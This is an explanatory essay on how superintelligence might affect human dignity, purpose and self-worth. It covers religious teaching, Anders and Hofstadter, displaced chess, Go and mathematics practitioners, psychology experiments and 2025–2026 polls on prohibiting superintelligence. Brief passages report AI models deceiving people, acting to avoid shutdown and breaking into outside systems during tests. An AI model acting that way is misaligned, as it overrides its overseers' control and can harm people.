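Many religious people believe that human worth doesn't depend on intelligence. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, warns that treating the two as equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. It states that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills, "cognitive and technological achievements" or success, but comes from being created in the image of God, and remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an old person who is suffering. On this account, superintelligence couldn't reduce human dignity.

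Elsewhere, the same note gives intelligence more importance, describing it as an essential aspect of how God made humans in his image and as what sets them apart from animals. The two claims are compatible if dignity comes from having a human nature, which includes reason, rather than from being able to reason. This is a religious form of the argument from species membership. Unlike the secular form, it has a reply to the objection that machines might belong to a more intelligent kind, which is that God made humans in his image, while humans made the machines.

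The Vatican also argues that AI can perform tasks but can't think, lacks a body and can't replicate moral discernment. Its account of dignity doesn't need these claims, because if worth doesn't depend on ability, humans would keep theirs even if AI overcame all these limits. Christians who base their confidence on what machines can't do are making a riskier argument, since the next model might be able to do it.

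Christians have also long believed in minds superior to their own. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whom the note quotes on the intellect, thought that angels understood things far better than humans and that the human intellect was the lowest of all. Believers lived with this idea without thinking themselves worthless, but they also believed that angels were good, and they didn't have to compete with angels for jobs.

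Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. He said AI now posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". In the United States, Southern Baptist leaders and other evangelicals issued a statement of principles in 2019 that affirmed the equal worth of every person and rejected assigning human worth or dignity to technology.

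Older scriptures are mixed on whether human dignity depends on intelligence. A passage in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, contrasts a king, who stamps identical coins from one die, with God, who makes each person different, so everyone may say that the world was created for them, whatever their abilities. But in a story in the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava makes an artificial man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and turns him back to dust. The test in that story is the ability to answer, which chatbots now have. In the Qur'an, God honours all the children of Adam, yet he tells the angels to bow to Adam after Adam shows that he knows names they don't. Believers who want to keep dignity separate from intelligence have good support in their traditions, but they have to choose which passages to rely on.

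### Shame and the fear of becoming relics

Secure moral status may not be much comfort to someone who feels useless. The German philosopher Günther Anders called one version of this feeling "Promethean shame". *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (Tian, 2026) describes it as what humans feel when faced with the perfection of the machines they have made. Anders developed the idea in a 1956 book, partly from diary entries about a 1942 visit to a technology exhibition in California. The friend who went with him hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed to bring such clumsy tools among such precise ones. Anders thought the friend was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured.

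It's an odd kind of shame, because people are usually ashamed in front of someone, and the machines at the exhibition couldn't see them. Anders may also have inferred too much from a pair of hands. But the idea is more plausible now than it was in 1942, because a machine that can talk can point out people's mistakes, even tactfully.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong. He was more upset by EMI, a program that imitated composers. His former student Melanie Mitchell writes in a 2019 book that when he played music experts a piece by Chopin and one by EMI, most of them picked EMI's as the real Chopin. Hofstadter told a meeting at Google that if machines could produce such things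 easily, "we will be relics". In 2023 he said that AI might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and that thinking about it made him feel diminished.

Being outdone is only part of what troubles Hofstadter. He had believed that great music came from the depths of a person who had lived and suffered, and EMI suggested that some of it could come from cutting up and rearranging old scores. That would change what people think of Chopin as well as of machines. One can answer that a listener moved by the mazurkas was really moved, and that Chopin had no Chopin to copy. This is a fair point about EMI, but it helps less against a machine that invents a style of its own. (Psychologists have run experiments on how people react when machines threaten human uniqueness, which the next section covers.)

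### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that machines are safe, everyone is rich and no practical problem is left, then asks what people would have to live for. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid work, from deep redundancy, in which they make nearly all other effort pointless too.

Shallow redundancy is fairly easy to imagine, because retired people and the idle rich already live with it. They look after their grandchildren, keep fit and redecorate their houses. Under deep redundancy, a pill would keep them fitter than exercise does, a machine that knew their taste would choose better curtains, and a robot might even be better with the grandchildren. They could still do these things, but would know that it achieved nothing extra. Deep redundancy goes further than Amodei's and Altman's pictures of people swimming and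 playing games, because enjoyment would be the only reason left to swim.

Bostrom replies that people could have more pleasure than they do now and more interesting experiences, and that they could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Finally, other people and traditions could give them purposes that no machine can fulfil, such as cooking a birthday dinner for a friend who wants them in particular to cook it.

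The point about artificial purposes is stronger than it may sound. Climbers take hard routes up mountains that have a cable car on the other side, and they don't seem to feel foolish for it. But a climber can return to a job or a family that needs her, and nobody knows whether games would be enough for someone who had nothing else. The birthday dinner avoids that problem because the friend's wish is real, though it depends on people still wanting things from one another when machines could supply something better.

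### Chess and Go players after defeat

Chess and Go players have already gone through a small version of this. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997. In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost to AlphaGo four games to one.

Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one, there was an entity he couldn't defeat. He later said that he had learned Go as a kind of art, that losing had felt like the collapse of his world, and that he could no longer enjoy playing. He kept his moral status and most of his rank among humans, so his is a nearly pure case of lost felt worth.

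Most other players carried on. Chess became more popular after computers overtook every human, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and a television drama about a chess prodigy. In Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used an AI program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had barely changed for decades, but after superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and tried more new ideas, apparently because they were learning from the programs.

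This is encouraging, but games differ from most work. Spectators want to see people compete, whereas an employer or a patient usually just wants the result. Organisers can ban computers, and a player who is weaker than a machine can still be world champion because the title is only open to humans. Each game also starts afresh, so a machine's brilliant win doesn't leave people with less to achieve.

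### Young mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, since once a machine has proved a theorem, no person can be the first to prove it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question open for about ninety years about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. That autumn, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, wrote a questionnaire for young mathematicians in their department. It spread, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions replied. They published the results in October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*.

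*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of those who answered the question thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a couple of months earlier, while 9% thought they were more likely to. Motivation to do research had fallen for 77% and risen for 10%. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be very unhappy and 6 would be very happy. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to.

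Radar Digital also repeats the students' warning that participants chose to take part, so the sample doesn't represent all mathematicians. Those who were upset probably had more reason to reply. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds more results on October 6, and before an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, which a machine had checked but no human yet understood.

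The 70% figure doesn't directly measure respondents' sense of their own worth. The question, which Romero quotes, was about the probability of continuing, not the desire to. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports the result as a fall in willingness to continue, but someone can badly want to stay and see no jobs available. And 76% expected AI to make permanent posts harder to get. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year a university pays a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of computing for a professor. Graduate students in many fields faced poor prospects long before AI, but that can't explain a change over two months.

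Other answers relate more directly to people's sense of their own worth. Woodruff told *Scientific American* about a young colleague who had said, "I feel useless." Some respondents who took a question to their supervisors were told to ask AI. Others said that professors kept sending them AI-generated proofs to check. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% of the users paid for it themselves. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind.

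The respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a subject deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, with solving problems third. A machine that solves problems would still leave plenty to understand, and some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", which means turning machine proofs into explanations that humans can follow. But more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave mathematics than do only that.

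One of them explained why by comparing a proof from AI to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound and you can walk across, but you have never touched the rock in the valley, so you don't know why the bridge has to be there. If this is right, people understand mathematics largely by struggling with problems themselves, and they lose much of that understanding without the struggle. It would also explain why mathematicians mind some uses of AI more than others. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that people feel less threatened by systems that act as powerful search engines. Mathematicians who use these systems still have to work through the problems themselves.

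Many established mathematicians think their profession has confused a mathematician's worth with their rank. Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh complained in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that AI's test results had strengthened the image of mathematics as a competition. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want to replace an "ownership culture", in which credit goes to whoever proves something first, with one that values judgment, explanation and teaching. Melanie Matchett Wood told Tang and Zhao (2026), in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, that AI should increase human understanding, not replace it. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further, arguing that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so it can't flourish just because machines are producing truths.

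Aougab's definition makes mathematics more like chess, where a machine's win doesn't count as a human's loss. Some mathematicians already treat it this way and refuse to use AI at all. Chu (2026) reports in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* that a panel at MIT discussed these "AI vegans". But audiences pay to watch people play chess, while the bodies that fund mathematics mostly pay for results. Several respondents suspected that proof digestion appealed mainly to professors with permanent jobs and to technology companies. They asked who would pay thousands of young people to explain what machines had already proved, and how soon machines would do the explaining as well.

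## How people react to the thought of a superior machine

Anders based his idea of Promethean shame largely on what one friend did with his hands, and Hofstadter described his own reaction. Psychologists have tested larger groups, usually by describing different machines to different people and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments describe a machine that acts on its own or has feelings, and few describe one that outthinks people, so they test only parts of the idea of superintelligence.

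### Fear of machines that act on their own

Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish realistic threats, which endanger something tangible such as jobs, resources or safety, from symbolic threats, which endanger a group's values or its sense of what makes it special. A robot that could do a warehouse worker's job is a realistic threat to her, while a program that writes better poems than any human may be a symbolic threat even to people who have never earned money from poetry.

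Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed American participants a video of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as only able to follow commands. People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat, both realistic and symbolic. These participants also disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often explained more of these attitudes than symbolic threat did.

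In this study, though, "autonomous" included being able to disobey. Someone might be happy with a robot that decides for itself how to clean the house, but not with one that won't stop when told to. The viewers may have been reacting mainly to the prospect of losing control.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Corion does calculations, solves problems and looks things up, and it never disobeys anyone. In the autonomous version, it can turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, it decides to stop doing maths and read about wind. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities. Everyone then read that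 Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards, they answered questions about AI in general, such as whether it might harm future generations and whether it deserves respect.

The table gives each effect size as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The figures for the last two experiments were converted from the published test statistics.

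| Experiment | People | Autonomy raised threat by | Sentience raised threat by | Autonomy raised moral concern by | Sentience raised moral concern by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not tested | 0.44 | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 | not tested | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no clear effect | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no clear effect | 0.24 | 0.28 |

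Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does, while sentience raises moral concern more. The two larger experiments, which varied both qualities at once, support this, but the two smaller ones found slight differences in the opposite direction. The effects on threat are also small. With a difference of 0.11, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion would see more threat than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

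Descriptions of Corion had even less effect on what people wanted done. Describing it as autonomous never clearly changed support for banning advanced kinds of AI. Describing it as sentient increased that support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. The third experiment took place after ChatGPT came out, which may have changed how people interpreted the story, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

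People also found it hard to imagine autonomy and feeling separately. They credited the sentient Corion with more autonomy and the autonomous Corion with more feeling, although neither description mentioned the added quality. Someone who hears that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals may therefore also imagine it has feelings, which Bostrom's definition doesn't require.

### How people defend what makes them special

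Robots can trouble people even when nobody's job is at stake. Ferrari and colleagues (2016) cite a study in which 900 Japanese people commented freely on videos of humanlike robots in everyday life. Many comments expressed fear that the robots would threaten human relationships and identity.

People can deal with a symbolic threat by deciding that what the machine does isn't so important. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often turned to what AI still couldn't do. For their experiments, which Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they listed ten human attributes that AI seemed to share, including logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctively human, including humour, love and morality. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second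 list.

About 800 other people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable traits of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", and they found it again when they simply told people that AI was improving.

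The researchers had also expected people to play down the shared attributes, but people who read about AI and people who read about trees rated logic as equally essential to being human. If those who read about AI were defending human rank, it is odd that they didn't play down the traits on which machines were catching up. A simpler explanation is that reading about a machine makes people think about how they differ from it, whether or not they feel threatened.

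*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* found something that at first seems to conflict with this. After exposure to language models, people rated their own minds more highly but were less inclined to think that mental capacities were unique to humans, according to the 2024 study. The results are compatible, because an attribute can be essential without being unique. Breathing is essential to being human, and mice do it too. (Whether uniqueness matters morally is a separate question, which the previous section covered.)

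People may also deny that a machine has the attributes they value. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues showed 204 people either a picture of a present-day robot or a photograph of a human. They told some who saw the photograph that it showed an advanced humanoid robot. People expected to feel less comfortable with this supposed robot than with the same person labelled as human, but more comfortable than with the real robots.

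Later experiments in the series suggest why. People tended to deny that perfectly humanlike robots had intangible qualities such as a soul, consciousness or empathy, apparently because the robots weren't biological. When the researchers described the robots as working in hazardous places, people thought the robots were less able to understand harm and cared less about what happened to them. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the way people believe an animal has less of a mind when they see the animal as food, and conclude that people deny robots abilities when it suits them.

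The experiment on hazardous work supports that conclusion fairly well, since dangerous work is not evidence of lower intelligence. The other results are more ambiguous. Someone who doubts that a machine can be conscious may be favouring their own species, or may think, as some philosophers do, that consciousness depends on biology.

### How machines change what people think of one another

Machines that seem to have feelings can make people seem less human, according to Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*. Their explanation has three steps:

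1. A machine that shows emotion seems to have something like a human mind, so people start to place it in the same category as humans.
2. They still think it has less of a mind than a human does.
3. Their idea of the whole category therefore shifts towards the machine, and real people seem slightly less human.

LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes one study in which people who saw robots dancing were more likely to support practices such as replacing workers' meals with shakes.

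The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities, which is the result most directly relevant to superintelligence. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports that when Kim and McGill gave the dancing robot infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, it made people seem more human. Kim and McGill expected this, because an extreme example serves as a contrast instead of blending into the category. For instance, people feel less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, but not after comparing themselves with a moderately athletic celebrity.

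X-ray vision makes a robot strange without making it cleverer, so that example doesn't establish that superintelligence would make people appreciate one another more. The Jordan example also suggests that a contrast can hurt, since people who compared themselves with a superintelligence might feel both more human and more stupid. A machine that understood feelings better than any therapist might not seem like a contrast at all, and Kim and McGill's theory doesn't clearly predict how people would react to it.

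People may also come to think of themselves as machines. *LLMorphism* (2026) gives that name to the mistaken belief that human minds work like language models, for example that people speak by predicting the next word. It predicts, but does not show, that people who believe this will see workers as easier to replace and hold one another less responsible for their actions. It also predicts that heavy use of AI could strengthen the belief by making the comparison familiar, or weaken it by showing users where the comparison fails.

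### Whether a common rival unites people

In some science fiction, people set aside their quarrels when aliens arrive. Social psychology partly supports this idea, since people often identify more strongly with their own group when another group is present. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, asked whether AI could have this effect.

In Wang and Peng's first study, 806 Chinese adults reported how much hands-on experience they had with AI and how much they identified with all humans, over and above their identification with Chinese people. The correlation was 0.30 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so experience with AI accounted for about 9% of the differences between people in how much they identified with all humans. Mere exposure to AI products, which doesn't require understanding them, had no such link. When Wang and Peng repeated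 the study with 886 people, the direct link was too weak to distinguish from chance, but they still found an indirect one. People with more experience saw AI as more humanlike and closer to human ability, and people who saw it that way identified more with humankind.

A correlation can't show that AI caused any of this. People who are curious about the wider world may also be more eager to try new technology. The measure is also flawed because someone can score highly by caring little about their own country instead of caring a lot about humanity.

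Other research suggests that machines turn people against each other. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes work by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. In one study, people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should be the first to lose theirs.

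In a further study of 981 people, Wang and Peng found that those who agreed that AI would "replace almost all of our jobs" identified slightly more with humankind. This doesn't fit the expectation that symbolic threats unite people while threats to jobs divide them. A threat to nearly everyone's job may give people a common problem, while a threat to only some jobs gives them a reason to argue about whose should go.

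### Automation and belief in God

Automation may weaken the faith behind the religious accounts in the previous section, which describe a human dignity that no machine could undermine. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as with illness or money, and need it less when machines seem able to provide that help.

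Researchers first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using surveys of about two million people. After allowing for wealth and other technology, they found that the importance of religion fell by about 3% a decade in countries with many industrial robots but barely changed in countries with few. American cities showed a similar pattern. But few people think of industrial robots, which do jobs such as welding car doors, as superior minds. Places that buy many robots may also differ from others in ways that the researchers didn't measure.

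Jackson and colleagues followed New Zealanders for eleven years and found that people whose jobs were more exposed to AI had markedly lower odds of believing in God. Among the 5,542 people who had answered at least six times, the same person's odds were only about 2% lower when their job involved more exposure. The researchers estimated exposure from how important programming was to each occupation, so a web developer in 2010 counted as highly exposed to AI.

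An experiment with 1,400 people tested for a direct effect. Half read about three advances in AI, including ChatGPT, and half read about three advances in other sciences, such as a discovery about the brain and sign language. Participants found the two sets equally impressive. They then rated how far each advance had strengthened or weakened their religious conviction, and the ratings were 0.71 points lower for AI. The gap was 1.05 points among religious people and 0.19 among the rest, which could be due to chance. Participants also associated AI less with the laws of nature, and this statistically accounted for the whole effect on conviction.

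The experiment randomly assigned the articles, so it is stronger evidence about cause than the surveys. But participants had to judge how a text had affected their faith, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. A believer might say that ChatGPT weakens their conviction because it seems like something that would. Asking about belief itself some weeks later would be a better test.

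### What warnings change

Critics of the AI industry often complain that calling a program's output "thinking" or "deciding" misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Most participants read several pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Half of these readers saw articles that described the systems in human terms, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

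The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared thirteen measures of opinion, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether it will replace experts. The evidence favoured no meaningful difference on twelve of them and was unclear on the other.

The researchers gave another 97 people articles that warned of catastrophe, including one that said AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for social impact was about 147,000, meaning the results were that many times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. This is overwhelming evidence of a shift, but it doesn't measure how large the shift was.

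The warning made readers more negative about AI, but surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether it made them more afraid that humans would lose control of it. The finding about safety testing is also less certain than the one about society, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions.

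How someone presents a machine can affect what people think it is. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that short videos presenting language models as companions made viewers credit them with more mental capacities. Opinions about jobs and safety may depend more on what people think AI will do than on whether they think it has a mind.

A live argument can also change minds, at least immediately afterwards. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 estimated, both before and after the talk, the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised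 their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. People with less settled opinions are probably easier to persuade, though the experts may also have known better counterarguments. The audience had chosen to come and started out far more worried than most people, and one of the researchers was the speaker. There was also no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from people feeling awkward about telling pollsters at the talk that it hadn't persuaded them.

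Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw none.

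Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The next experiment, with more people, found no drop. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whatever headlines they saw.

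This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. Governments have a harder choice, because time and money that a regulator spends on extinction risk can't be spent on anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Changing someone's estimate of a risk may not make them act on it either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, because these are closer to people's everyday concerns. The group works in advocacy and campaigning, which gives it practical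 experience but also an interest in finding messages that work.

### From a short experiment to a lasting attitude

Random assignment can show that a text changed people's answers a few minutes later, but not what they will think next month, after reading a dozen other things about AI. Most of these effects may fade, but Hou and colleagues raise the possibility that an effect too small to detect in one session could build up when people encounter the same language every day.

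The effect of sentience on perceived threat and the apparent distraction in Hoes and Gilardi's work both disappeared in larger experiments, which is another reason for caution. The effect of autonomy on perceived threat is more trustworthy because it appeared each time.

Readers also have no practical dealings with an imaginary machine like Corion, which never fixes their code or takes their jobs. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment in which some of the 220 participants talked briefly with a real one. Their paper, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, reports that this affected narrower feelings but not attitudes to AI as a whole. A single conversation is a weak test of what years of use might do, but the result suggests that people don't necessarily revise their whole view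 of AI after meeting one example.

Years of using AI could make people less defensive. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Even the participants in the Corion experiments reported using AI only occasionally. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, heavy users rated AI's abilities more highly than other people did, but this may be because using AI impressed them or because they already thought highly of it and so used it more.

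A stronger test would be to give a random half of a large group free access to the best AI for six months, and ask both halves the same questions before, during and after. The group would need to include people whose work the AI did better than they could, since only they would experience being outdone. The young mathematicians surveyed in 2026 had that experience, but not as part of an experiment.

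## What the public wants done about superintelligence

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and most think nobody should build a superintelligence until it is safe. Far fewer choose a ban when pollsters also offer strict rules as an option. The percentages depend heavily on who wrote the question and what alternatives it gave.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The most detailed survey on the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre runs. The institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence and published the results alongside a public call for one, so it had a stake in the answers. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, questioned 2,000 American adults for the survey between September 29 and October 5, 2025.

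Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave respondents definitions before they answered. It defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, such as running a company's strategy for several years. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Respondents also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

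According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of Americans surveyed wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI under present conditions. This included 30% who said it should never be developed and about 34% who would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. For expert-level AI the total was 57%, with 17% saying never and 40% willing to allow it on the same condition. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

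The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% to say that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" in the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). But that 95% includes roughly 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes and 16% whose position Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, so the 64% is a fairer summary.

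Respondents also rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI. These are the shares who called each one a good reason:

| To develop it | | Not to develop it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Possible human extinction | 66% |
| Creating abundance | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
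| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Power for whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and settling space | 56% | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human abilities and consciousness | 53% | Transforming society and human values | 61% |

Extinction and replacement rank near the top of the list of dangers, but the top five are within two points of each other, so their order means little. The promise of solving scientific problems persuaded as many people as the threat of extinction did. Many people who want to hold back superhuman AI must therefore also see large benefits in it.

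Oddly, 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may think the danger is too remote to count. Others probably read "very bad" as a description of extinction, an easy mistake when the question asks whether something terrible is a good reason not to do something.

Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Extinction was a good reason for 79% of the highest scorers and 48% of the lowest. Some link between scores and worry was inevitable, because people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who already believed in those dangers scored higher. The gap may therefore overstate how much more the best-informed people worry.

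The policy questions have a similar weakness, because respondents judged each approach separately and could support several at once, including ones that conflict. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64%. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both.

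Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and describes them as randomly selected. If the panel was opt-in, random selection from it would not produce a probability sample.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence accompanied the survey in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

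Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. People from both sides of American politics signed it, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

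Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's, so a prohibition based on it would begin earlier, possibly by several years given how uneven AI's abilities are.

Stuart Russell signed the statement, but said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone can meet its conditions. The statement would work like drug licensing if developers could satisfy them in three years, but it would be a permanent ban if they never could.

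Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that statements like this are too vague to turn into policy. He has a point, because the text doesn't specify who would declare that scientists agree, or who would stop a company in a country that hadn't joined. Researchers may also be unable to show that a superintelligence is safe without building something close to one. Supporters can answer that developers could demonstrate control of weaker systems before moving to stronger ones, much as drug trials proceed in stages. But a method that controls one generation of AI may fail on the next.

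### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 superintelligence was no longer an obscure subject. Several companies' models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning, and Dario Amodei had called on America's leading AI companies to slow down together. Several polling organisations began surveys within about two weeks.

Public First ran Politico's poll of 2,064 respondents online on September 13–15. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that another 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. The word "terrified" in that title seems too strong for people who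 picked "moderate" from a list.

Respondents to the same poll chose between pausing development because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits. They favored a pause by 48% to 31%. Kamala Harris's voters favored it by 58% to 28%, while Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. About half of all respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

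That week's CBS poll let people choose something between pausing AI development and carrying on. Its main finding, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The best sample comes from a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was developing too quickly (76% compared with 54%). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government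 to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

The most direct question about human survival is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten it, 38% of them "very" concerned. But when people had to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI. The majority's answer is closer to Nielsen's worry about what people would do with obedient machines than to the fear of a machine takeover. A prohibition on superintelligence would address both worries, but someone who mainly fears criminals and hostile governments may care more about who gets to use the AI that already exists.

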